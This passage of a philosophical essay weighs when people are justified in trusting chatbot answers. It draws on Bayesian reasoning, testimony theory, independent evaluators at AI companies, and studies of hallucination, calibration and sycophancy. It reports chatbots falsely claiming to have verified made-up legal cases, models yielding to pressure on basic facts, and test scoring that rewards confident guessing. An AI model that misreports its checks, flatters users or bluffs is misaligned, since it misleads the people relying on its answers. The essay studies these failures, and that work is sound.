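Magnus is more persuasive about the other methods. A plausible style is a poor sign of expertise in a system that learned style from experts' writing. Checking whether the content is plausible can only rule answers out. ChatGPT once told him that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis in the philosophy of science was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone can see from the name that this is wrong. But an answer that listed a James, a Rudner and a Douglas would not deserve belief just for being plausible, because the chatbot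 might state a guess in the same tone as a fact.

The same example shows how testing a chatbot on familiar material can mislead. With an ordinary source, correct answers on what a reader knows are a good sign about the rest, because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where hers did. Only a handful of papers use the name "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis". When asked about it at the start of a conversation, ChatGPT said that it had no information. If Magnus first asked about inductive risk, a well-known related topic, ChatGPT could give a pretty good answer, but it would then write several paragraphs about the thesis, often terrible ones. A reader who tested ChatGPT on the familiar topic first could therefore have got a worse answer about the thesis than if she had asked about it directly.

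Magnus says that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. A reader could compare the chatbot's answers with more traditional sources, but he wonders why she would then consult the chatbot at all.

Magnus's examples come from 2023, when ChatGPT usually answered from memory. That summer a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not access. Magnus remarked that real citation requires the older procedure of looking things up in a library's records. Many systems now look things up and link to what they find.

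This weakens his argument considerably. A reader who opens a link can apply the usual methods to the page, such as checking whether the advice about her tablets comes from a drug regulator or from a shop selling supplements. A system that searches may also find the few papers on an obscure thesis. And there is now a good reason to consult a chatbot alongside other sources, because it can help find them, as a librarian would.

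Links alone don't solve the problem. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that a user must also be able to tell whether a source supports the particular claim, see why the system selected it, and challenge the answer if something looks wrong. A drug label could mention both of the woman's medicines without discussing their combination. She can't easily find out which pages the system passed over, and if she never opens the link, she is still in the position Magnus describes. But with links, she relies on the system to choose and summarise pages rather than to recall pharmacology, and she can check a summary against its source.

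Magnus ends with advice adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins, which is not to trust chatbots without a reason that one can explain clearly. This is close to the local reductionist view. Magnus does not claim to have proved that chatbots can never deserve trust.

### When a good record is not enough

Suppose a user's reason for trusting a chatbot is its good record. The chatbot affirms 90% of the true claims it is asked about and 10% of the false ones. She asks about a claim that she thinks is as likely to be true as false, and the chatbot affirms it. Out of 1,000 such claims, the chatbot would affirm 450 of the 500 true ones and 50 of the 500 false ones. Since 450 of the 500 claims it affirms are true, the probability that her claim is true rises from 50% to 90%.

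Now suppose the claim had a 1% probability of being true to begin with. It might be that two widely used medicines, which nobody has ever linked, are dangerous together. Out of 1,000 claims like this, 10 are true, and the chatbot affirms 9 of them. But it also affirms 99 of the 990 false ones. Of the 108 claims it affirms, 9 are true, so the chatbot's affirmation raises the probability from 1% to only about 8%.

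Both results come from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If *p* is the probability of the claim beforehand, *t* the share of truths that the system affirms and *f* the share of falsehoods that it affirms, then the probability after it affirms the claim is:

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Probability beforehand | Truths affirmed | Falsehoods affirmed | Probability afterwards |
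| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |

If the chatbot gets better at recognising truths, its affirming the unlikely claim hardly makes that claim more probable. To raise the claim's probability to 90%, the chatbot would have to affirm only about one in every thousand false claims.

The chatbot in the first two rows gives the right verdict on 90% of claims in both cases, so the user cannot decide from its average accuracy whether to believe a surprising claim. High average accuracy can also mislead. If one pair of medicines in a hundred is dangerous, a program that answered "safe" every time would be right 99% of the time. But its answer would be worthless, because the probability that a pair was safe would be 99% both before and after it.

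The warning raises the chance of danger eightfold, to 8%. That is a good reason to call the pharmacist, but not nearly enough to justify believing the warning.

Further sources could make up the difference if their mistakes were independent. Three sources, each as reliable as the chatbot in the example, would together raise the probability from 1% to about 88%. Asking one chatbot three times would raise it much less, because the chatbot would tend to repeat its mistakes.

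Some improbable statements need less support than this. If a chatbot says that a town has 48,213 inhabitants, a user may reasonably believe it, even though that exact number was very improbable beforehand. If the chatbot were wrong, it could have given any of thousands of other numbers, so it would have been very unlikely to give this one. There is more reason to worry about yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer, and about questions with a popular wrong answer that appears throughout the training text.

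The user may also be a poor judge of what is surprising. Hume's Indian prince reasoned well when he refused to believe in frost, but he was wrong. Similarly, a patient may be astonished by something every pharmacologist knows. If she realises how little she knows about drugs, she shouldn't start from a figure as low as 1%. But recognising her ignorance doesn't help with claims that surprise experts too. An AI system needs the best record for these claims, which are among the most valuable it could make.

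### Which record counts

Any figure for how often a system gives false answers comes from a particular collection of questions. Imagine that a chatbot answers 95% of health questions correctly, 85% of questions about drug interactions, and 70% of those about the woman's type of blood-pressure tablet. Her question belongs to all three groups, so it is unclear which figure applies to it. Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. A narrower group resembles her question more closely but contains fewer tested answers, and the narrowest group, her question exactly as she words it today, contains none.

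Magnus thinks it makes no sense to give a chatbot a single percentage for reliability, because the figure would change with the model, the date, the topic and the phrasing. Heersmink and colleagues make a similar point about the law and medical exams that ChatGPT passed. Critics suspected that it was reliable only on subjects that its training text covered well. Users could not see that text, so they could not tell whether a given question was about one of those subjects.

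Human experts have uneven knowledge too, but people have a fair idea of where the gaps are. A doctor who can explain how an antibiotic works almost certainly knows that some patients are allergic to it. A cardiologist may know little about skin diseases, but she is probably aware of that. AI systems, by contrast, can do very well on one task and fail on a closely related one, a pattern that Karnatak and colleagues, among others, call the jagged frontier. They point out that a source can be reliable on average without recognising where it is unreliable, and they conclude that average reliability doesn't justify relying on a particular answer.

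That conclusion is right if the average covers a mixture of easy and hard questions, but it cannot be right in general, because all evidence from a track record concerns other cases. A sensible rule is to use the narrowest group that contains enough tested answers, and to use evidence from a wider group only where there is no reason to expect a difference. The woman could use results for common antibiotics in general if hers is a common one, but she shouldn't use results for healthy volunteers if her kidneys are failing.

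"Enough" may mean a large number of tests. If she tests twenty answers and all are correct, the error rate could still be as high as 14%, because a system with that error rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of answering all twenty correctly. To be equally confident that a chatbot affirms fewer than one falsehood in a thousand, she would have to test it on about 3,000 false claims of the right kind and find that it rejected every one. She might have to start again after an update. A laboratory could do this much testing, but no patient is going to.

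### Reasons that somebody else holds

Most people's ideas about how reliable AI systems are come from developers, testers or the press. That is testimony, so on a strict reading of (a) it doesn't count, and hardly anyone is justified in believing a chatbot about something they can't check themselves. This is easier to accept than the same conclusion about people, since everyone managed without chatbots until recently. But the strict reading would also make most people's trust in thermometers, aeroplanes and vaccines unjustified.

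A looser condition seems more reasonable, on which the reasons may rest on what people say but not on the word of the AI system itself. Coady's charge of circularity applied to people who use testimony to show that testimony in general is reliable. A user who believes a human tester about a machine is not arguing in a circle, so long as the tester checked the machine against something else. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real did argue in a circle. (The condition becomes harder to meet as testers hand more of their work to AI.)

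That leaves ordinary dependence on experts. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with a list of things Hardwig believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat is of a particular kind. He argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe something if she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it, even if she can't gather, judge or understand the expert's evidence herself. If that made her belief irrational, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, which would be absurd.

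Hardwig denies that the layperson's reasons are evidence for the claim itself. This is a strange use of "evidence", since an informed person's statement makes a claim more probable in the Bayesian sense. But he says that most of his argument needs only the weaker point that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's.

Experts also have to rely on what others tell them. Hardwig describes a physics paper on short-lived particles that had 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and five groups in different places analysed it. In a paper like this, many authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the community knows these things and no individual does.

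A layperson can ask other experts about an expert, as when a patient asks several doctors to recommend a cardiologist. Hardwig says this only extends and refines the layperson's reliance on experts. It can still help, though. Similarly, a user could rely on a tester's judgment of a chatbot, but would need some reason to think the tester competent and honest.

Hardwig requires a sound chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence, but when an AI system predicts an interaction that nobody has studied, no such person exists. The testers know only that its earlier predictions usually came true. Heersmink and colleagues discuss a related problem, which the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod calls the "epistemic responsibility gap". For most instruments, some expert understands the device and can assure everyone else that it is working properly, but no expert understands a language model well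 enough to vouch for everything it produces.

The gap is probably narrower than this suggests. Doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades without understanding how they work, because trials showed that the drugs were effective. Testers could vouch for an AI system on similar grounds, for the version and the kinds of question they had tested. They couldn't give the blanket assurance that Grindrod has in mind, but a user with one question only needs assurance about that kind of question.

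Users might not even need to know about the tests. Goldberg (2017), in *Epistemically engineered environments*, argues that people who rely on an instrument depend on the practices of those who design and make it. These practices entitle users to expect that the instrument is reliable, that they can interpret it, and that somebody will tell them about any change that affects how they should use it. Anyone familiar with social practices can infer that an established and legitimate one probably follows its own rules. Most people use kitchen scales on roughly this basis, without having read about how manufacturers test them.

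A user can also lose justification when expectations of this kind are not met. According to Goldberg, if an instrument fails because its makers did not do what the user was entitled to expect, her belief may not be justified, even though she noticed nothing wrong. Goldberg thinks that if people are entitled to expect somebody to keep clocks running, even a person who reads a stopped clock when it happens to show the correct time may not have a justified belief. Losing justification through someone else's neglect seems harsh, but it follows from letting justification depend partly on other people.

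No settled practice of this kind exists yet for chatbots. Makers of scales know what they owe their customers, and customers know what to expect. It is much less clear what a chatbot's user may expect when a new version gets worse at answering questions about drug interactions, or whether anyone would tell her. If she assumes that somebody must be checking, she is relying on a practice that people are still developing as if it were already established.

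Several recent proposals would help give people independent reasons to trust AI. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to demonstrate their competence and give falsifiable answers, with technical records of where information came from. They also propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's own resilience. Karnatak and colleagues want a system to indicate when an answer is uncertain or outside its reliable range and what the user should do about it, and to keep doing so when the user presses for a definite reply. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* recommends norms for individuals and institutions, and in legislation. It also recommends that people who can't assess a claim assess its source instead.

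The same paper warns that reliable AI could leave people with less incentive to understand things for themselves. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants institutions to hold the reasons for trusting AI. A hospital has grounds for trusting a drug-interaction checker only while somebody there, or somebody it relies on, can still recognise a bad answer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, two AI companies let outsiders examine evidence that the public could not see. In October, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and a workspace, and could use internal tools. OpenAI also had evaluators work inside the company, with limits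 on what they may publish. It had supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4, including tests for deception and hacking skill.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the arrangement in a way that closely fits Hardwig's account. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but says that some information about its safety work could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore examine the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. If METR has both, a member of the public can have good reasons to believe that METR has good reasons for what it says.

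Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can, however, require METR to remove certain sensitive material, and it did so within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, reports how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

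METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table helps readers see which conclusions they would have to accept on METR's word. Readers had to take much less on trust in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. METR stated there that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

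The November redactions matter more because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain. A second group of experts is most useful when evidence is ambiguous, but outside experts could not examine this material. The public learned what one group of qualified people thought of it, which has value but is weaker than a conclusion that several groups had tested.

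METR's independence is also in dispute. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before the October announcement, argues that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also argues that METR has too few staff, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

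Hardwig explains why a layperson should take this sort of objection seriously. Scientists can worry less about a colleague's bias because they can test his arguments and detect it. A layperson can't, so an expert's possible bias is one of the few good reasons she can have for doubting him. But bias doesn't count equally against everything he says. An evaluator who has friends at Anthropic and needs the company's permission to enter the building has a motive to play down bad news but little motive to invent it. Readers therefore have more reason to believe METR when it reports something unwelcome to Anthropic than when it reassures them.

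Tests that other people could repeat would give the public a reason for trust that depended less on METR's character. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar point when she said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, as EconoTimes reported.

None of these evaluators checks what Claude or ChatGPT tells patients about their tablets. They study dangers such as AI agents that deceive their developers, and a chatbot that showed no deception in their tests could still give wrong answers about drugs. The woman would need people who test the version she uses on drug interactions and tell her when an update has made their results out of date. The Turkish study of ChatGPT-5 was roughly this kind of test, but it covered intensive-care patients.

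## AI errors and false statements as reasons for doubt

Anti-reductionists hold that people are justified in believing what others tell them unless they have a defeater, such as evidence that the speaker is unreliable. Anyone who follows the news may already have a defeater for what chatbots say. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier.

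A report like this looks like an undercutting defeater, because it weakens a user's reason for believing an answer without giving her a reason to think the answer is false. If it applies to everything a chatbot says, the woman with the two medicines has a defeater before she types her question. She would then need a reason to think the particular answer she gets is sound, which reductionists require even without a defeater.

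Everyone knows that people lie and make mistakes, but anti-reductionists think we can still be justified in believing strangers. Knowing that a source is sometimes wrong can't be enough to make believing it unjustified. Suppose the superintendent of the factory says that one lamp in fifty is red and that the red lamps are scattered about the building. A visitor can still reasonably believe that the widget in front of her is red. If he says instead that every lamp in the packing room is red, she has a defeater in the packing room but not in the canteen. If she doesn't know which room she is in, she ought to find out before she trusts her eyes.

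How much reason the woman has for doubt therefore depends on how often chatbots are wrong about questions like hers and whether she could tell when they are.

### Easy questions and invented species

The best models now answer almost all easy questions correctly on a single try, but they are less reliable when asked repeatedly and in slightly different ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The questions came in families of four close variants, and the same five models averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across variants and repeated runs.

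These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks, because each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, which matters little to someone typing a question about tablets.

Which figure matters depends on what the user is doing. If she asks one question once, the single-try figure applies, and a source that is right 97 times in 100 hardly deserves suspicion. If she infers that a chatbot will be right about one antibiotic because it was right about a very similar one, the lower figure is a better guide.

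Many models have done much worse when asked about things that don't exist. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models were given 200 made-up species names and could answer "NA" for any unfamiliar species. In 33.6% of 11,399 attempts, the model assigned the invented species to a group as though it were real. The rate ranged from 0.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to 92% for a small Llama model. GPT-5 nano did slightly better than the much larger GPT-5, so the ability to decline when appropriate doesn't seem to depend only on how much a model has learned.

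The spread between models matters more here than the average. Someone who has heard only that "AI hallucinates" can't tell whether her chatbot is closer to the best of these models or the worst. She is like the visitor who knows that the factory has a red room but doesn't know whether she is in it.

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and there are newer measurements. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge that scores correct answers and hallucinations separately. According to Voss, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on this test in November 2026, the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. (Without a minimum, a model that declined every question would come first.) In the same month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and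 GPT-6.2 Astra second for correct answers. A user would need to know both how many questions a model can answer and whether it declines or gives a false answer when it doesn't know.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual methods of training and testing reward a model for guessing when it can't answer a question, rather than for responding "I don't know."

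Some of a model's errors originate when it learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, are arbitrary, so a model can't work them out from anything else. Kalai and colleagues show that, after this stage, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to invent at least about 20% of birthdays. The intuition is that when many facts in a collection appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. The result holds even if every training document is accurate. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, contrasts one-off details with grammar, whose patterns recur so often that they don't cause unavoidable errors.

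When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, the open model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Further training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. Suppose two models can each answer 80 of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the other 20, while the other guesses and gets 2 of them right. If a test gives a point for each correct answer and nothing for a mistake or "I don't know", the model that guesses scores 82 and the other scores 80, even though only the first gave false answers, 18 in all. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer who trains models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

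They propose that each question should state how confident a model must be before it answers, and that tests should penalise mistakes to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose probability of being right is *p* can then expect this score from answering:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

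The table gives the average score from answering. Declining always scores 0, so answering is worthwhile if that average is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* turns this condition into *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, which is true exactly when *p* > *t*.

| Probability of being right | No penalty (*t* = 0) | Penalty 1 (*t* = 50%) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 75%) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 90%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
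| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, even a wild guess scores better on average than "I don't know". The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.

This makes it harder to extend Burge's argument to chatbots. Burge assumed that a source behaving rationally doesn't make assertions about matters on which it is incompetent, but under the usual scoring, a perfectly rational test-taker would make such assertions.

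Some scoring has changed. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave factual accuracy 10% of the weight in its main index and avoiding hallucination 5%. If the hallucination score were the share of questions without a false answer, the guesser in the example would gain 0.2 points on the index for its two lucky answers and lose 0.9 for its 18 false ones. The other 85% of the index covers coding, science, office work and a difficult exam. Artificial Analysis has also built a separate index that includes an exam that lets models decline to answer.

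Better scoring won't remove every false answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can give wrong answers without guessing, by reproducing common human misconceptions. A model that was 95% confident in a popular myth would state it under every penalty in the table. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that no model will ever answer every question correctly, but that hallucinations are still not inevitable because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. If developers got models to do this, the fact that a chatbot answered would be some evidence that it wasn't guessing, and people would have better reason to trust chatbots by default than they do now.

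### How sure a chatbot claims to be

Instead of declining, a chatbot could answer and state its confidence. This would be very useful if the system were well calibrated, so that 80% of the claims it made with 80% confidence were true. The woman could then require 99% confidence before swallowing anything and ignore answers below that.

AI systems' statements about how sure they were of their answers were not dependable in 2025. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports calibration errors of up to 44% in tests of five commercial models. The models' use of words that strengthen or weaken a claim ranged from perfect to reversed, with more confident wording attached to worse answers. The paper also describes a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots passages from news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and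 publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. This is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, but results like it are the reason many people distrust chatbots.

Even a well-calibrated system could be misunderstood when it expresses uncertainty in words. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Numbers avoid some of this confusion but can make the system seem more precise than it is.

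*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tests how well 26 open models that work with images can predict their own accuracy on various abilities. Their predictions were off by 22 percentage points on average. The average error fell to 12.3 points after the models saw 15 of their own marked answers for each ability. Simply assuming that a model would keep scoring what it had scored so far was more accurate than the models' own predictions, with an average error of 8.7 points, and an estimate that also drew on other models' results was off by 5.8 points.

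The result favours reductionists, although the systems tested were not the leading commercial ones and their task differed from answering a typed question about medicines. A short record of marked answers was a better guide to accuracy than the systems' stated confidence. A chatbot's statement that it is 95% sure is more testimony from the same source, so the user needs some reason to believe that too.

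Training can improve calibration. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, argue that rewarding a model only for right answers often makes its calibration worse and leads it to give more wrong answers on other kinds of question. They had models state a confidence *q* after reasoning, and added to the reward a Brier score, a standard measure that penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is:

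0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*²

If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the expected squared error of the model's stated confidence, *q*, is smallest, at 0.21, when *q* is 70%. Claiming certainty would raise it to 0.3. The method improved both accuracy and calibration. But a user can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether its developer used it, so she still depends on someone measuring the result.

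### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, causes errors that depend on who is asking. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* traces sycophancy to training on human feedback. The paper describes it as especially dangerous when researchers present their own interpretations for criticism, because agreement will reinforce what they already thought.

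Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested how far models would give way on five facts that few people doubt: two and two make four, the Earth is round, evolution happened, people landed on the Moon, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. They held 20-turn conversations with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. The user gave no evidence against the facts. Some messages appealed to friendship and asked the model to show trust, while others argued that a model has only its training data and so can't really know anything.

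Every model gave in at least once, and the October models usually did so within three to eight turns. One of these, from DeepSeek, declared that the Earth was flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable. Some of the newer models rejected the appeals to friendship but gave in to the philosophical arguments. They conceded first that their confidence was only statistical, and then that they couldn't be sure about the fact in question.

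The study set a low bar for failure, counting a model as having failed if it agreed with the falsehood or suspended judgment at any turn in any one of five runs. The researchers did not test people in the same conversations, and some people might also say that the Earth is flat to end a 20-turn argument. Few patients argue with a chatbot in this way, so the study is weak evidence of how often ordinary users receive false agreement. It suggests, however, that the models treated even basic facts as claims to defend by argument, and withdrew them when they had no rebuttal left. Sokol and colleagues expect that people would more often admit they had no answer and still believe that the Earth is round.

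Newer models resisted for longer. Sokol and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported working to reduce sycophancy, but could not tell whether that work caused the improvement.

Another study, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026), found models that were too ready to correct people. It tested ten open models with messages of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is always yes. But when X was false, and the user said "I believe", "I think" or something similar, the models answered correctly only 48.3% of the time. They tended to check whether X was true instead. Telling them not to check raised the figure to 80.7%. The two studies are compatible, since a model could correct a single false remark and still give in after a long argument.

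On Burge's account, a hearer may presume that no special interest is influencing the speaker unless she sees a sign of one. With a sycophantic chatbot, that sign may be in her own message. Suppose a chatbot agrees with 95% of users' true opinions and 50% of their false ones, and that a user's opinion is as likely to be true as false. If the chatbot agrees with her, the probability that she is right rises only to about 66%. If it disagrees, the probability falls to about 9%. So she has less reason to believe the answers she was hoping for than the unwelcome ones. A user who has taken two medicines can reduce the problem by asking whether they interact without mentioning that she has already taken both.

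### False statements that a model can recognise

AI models sometimes make false statements even when they have the information to avoid them. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on terms and entities that do not exist. The six main models made up an answer 33.4% of the time on average when asked what one meant, but were wrong only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. If both figures cover the same terms, then in at least half of the cases where a model explained something fictitious, it would have correctly answered that it didn't exist if asked.

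The models were fairly small and old. Their overall rates differed greatly, at 73.3% for Gemma 3 and 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Models that were good at rejecting fictitious terms also tended to decline more questions about real ones.

If a person explained a word and then admitted, when asked, that no such word existed, we would say she had been bluffing, but we needn't attribute that motive to a model that does the same. Asking what a word means presupposes that the word exists, and a model trained to continue text may continue as if it does. But its answer still fails to reflect information that it could have used. This counts against extending Reid's or Burge's defence of default trust to models like these, because both assume that speakers normally say what they think. It is less of a problem for Lackey's view, which requires a speaker's statements to be reliable, in the sense of having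 a low error rate, whether or not they match what the speaker believes.

*PhantomBench* also suggests asking whether something exists before asking about it, as an easy precaution. For example, someone who comes across an unfamiliar drug name could first ask whether the drug exists.

### Whether people can spot a wrong answer

All these failures would matter much less if users could recognise false answers. Michaelian and Joseph Shieber doubt that people can do this even with human speakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, if they are right, hearers seldom have the reasons that reductionists require, and we have far less justification for believing each other than we thought.

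Dan Sperber and Paul Harris disagree. Sperber's view, as Ulmer and colleagues summarise it, is that people have a capacity for "epistemic vigilance", which helps protect them against both lies and honest mistakes. It depends mainly on how reliable the source seems and how plausible the content is, which people could judge well even if they were very bad at reading a liar's face. People also seem to learn from experience. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong, while speakers who hedged kept people's trust better.

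However well people judge what other people tell them, they have less evidence to go on when the source is a chatbot. Ulmer and colleagues point out that users see only the response, and can't assess the reasoning process or the intention behind it. Users are also poor judges of whether an answer is plausible when they don't know the subject. And confident chatbots lose credibility only if users discover their mistakes. If a chatbot wrongly says that two tablets don't interact, a patient who takes both and feels tired for a week may never connect the tiredness to the tablets.

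Signs of reliability can also mislead. Aydin, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Lighthouse*, cite earlier research in which citations significantly increased users' trust in a chatbot's answers even when the citations were random. Random citations are no evidence that an answer is true, so those users were responding to how the answers looked. Readers who never open the citations may therefore become more confident without being better informed. Aydin and colleagues add that members of the public may favour a system's answer over a historian's because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines.

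Training on human ratings can make this worse, because it reinforces whatever made a wrong answer look right to the raters. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how models can learn to maximise apparent confidence and fluency, which tend to earn reward, rather than accuracy. Other kinds of reward avoid this, since the Brier score penalises misplaced confidence and scores from automated tests don't depend on style. But neither helps much when nobody can check the answer, which is when users most need to be able to spot mistakes themselves.

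The court filings suggest a different weakness, which is that people don't always check an AI's answer even when they can. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes and risks severe penalties if it doesn't exist. Voss mentions one sanctions order of more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. These lawyers could have found the errors but evidently didn't look. We can't tell from the total number of filings what share of lawyers make this mistake, since nobody counts those who checked and deleted a bad citation.

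This is a problem for applying Fricker's version of local reductionism to AI, because her view relies on monitoring the speaker. If a chatbot's false answers look just like its true ones, finding nothing wrong is no evidence that it is trustworthy. Goldberg and Henderson face a similar problem because they require hearers to be alert, and even a very alert user can miss an error that leaves no sign. They could reply that she need only notice signs that are there, but then her alertness gives her little protection.

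Shieber and Michaelian's objection doesn't apply to reductionists who rely on test records instead of monitoring. It is damaging for human testimony because we usually have little evidence except the speaker in front of us. AI systems are much easier to test than people, and the results don't depend on whether users can spot a lie.

### Where the doubt applies

What the public knows about AI errors undermines the justification for believing some AI answers but not others. If someone asks a leading model a simple question about a well-documented subject, without hinting at the answer she wants, this knowledge is too weak a reason for doubt to matter. It is a strong reason for doubt if she asks for an obscure reference, asks about something that may not exist, or seeks approval for a decision she has already made.

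To know which kind of question she is asking, a user has to know something about how these systems fail. That is information about the source's reliability, which reductionists require. So anti-reductionists should agree that users often have to look for reasons before they believe an AI system. They can still disagree with strict reductionists about where those reasons may come from. An anti-reductionist, unlike a strict reductionist, can let a user take a newspaper's word that models have improved.

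Someone who has never heard that chatbots make things up has no such defeater, so an anti-reductionist might have to say that she is justified in believing more than a better-informed user is. Perrine said that the man with the alien's diary ought to have doubts, whether or not he does. Much the same is true of most adults who use chatbots, after several years of news about chatbots inventing court cases.

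Reports of AI errors also go out of date. ChatGPT was wrong about 67% of news articles in March 2025, but that is probably no longer a good reason to dismiss every chatbot. Someone who has read that the best models now get 97% of easy questions right may be just as mistaken if she expects the same accuracy on a question about a rare combination of drugs.

The woman with the two medicines is somewhere in between. If both are common, there is probably a good deal of accurate text about them. But she hopes to hear that they are safe to take together, and her wording may reveal it. A chatbot may also have learned less about the dangers of drugs than about their benefits. She therefore has more reason to doubt an answer that the combination is safe than a warning that it isn't. The patient in intensive care, with eight medicines and failing kidneys, has good reason to doubt either answer.

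## Deferring to an AI that is more reliable than its user

Doctors make mistakes, but most patients would make many more if they diagnosed themselves. Similarly, someone who consults an AI system that sometimes gives false answers may make more mistakes without it. Some philosophers think that if the system is right much more often than she is, she should set her own opinion aside. Others think she should weigh it together with the system's answer.

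### Authority without beliefs

An epistemic authority is a source in a much better position than the person consulting it to know the truth in some domain. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts a definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger that also requires the authority to be able and prepared to help the person with what she wants to find out, and requires her to correctly believe that it is. Authority is therefore relative to a person and a goal. A pharmacist is an authority on antibiotics for most customers but not for a professor of pharmacology. A program that names diseases correctly without explaining them could be an authority for a patient who wants to know what she has, but not for a student who wants to understand the disease.

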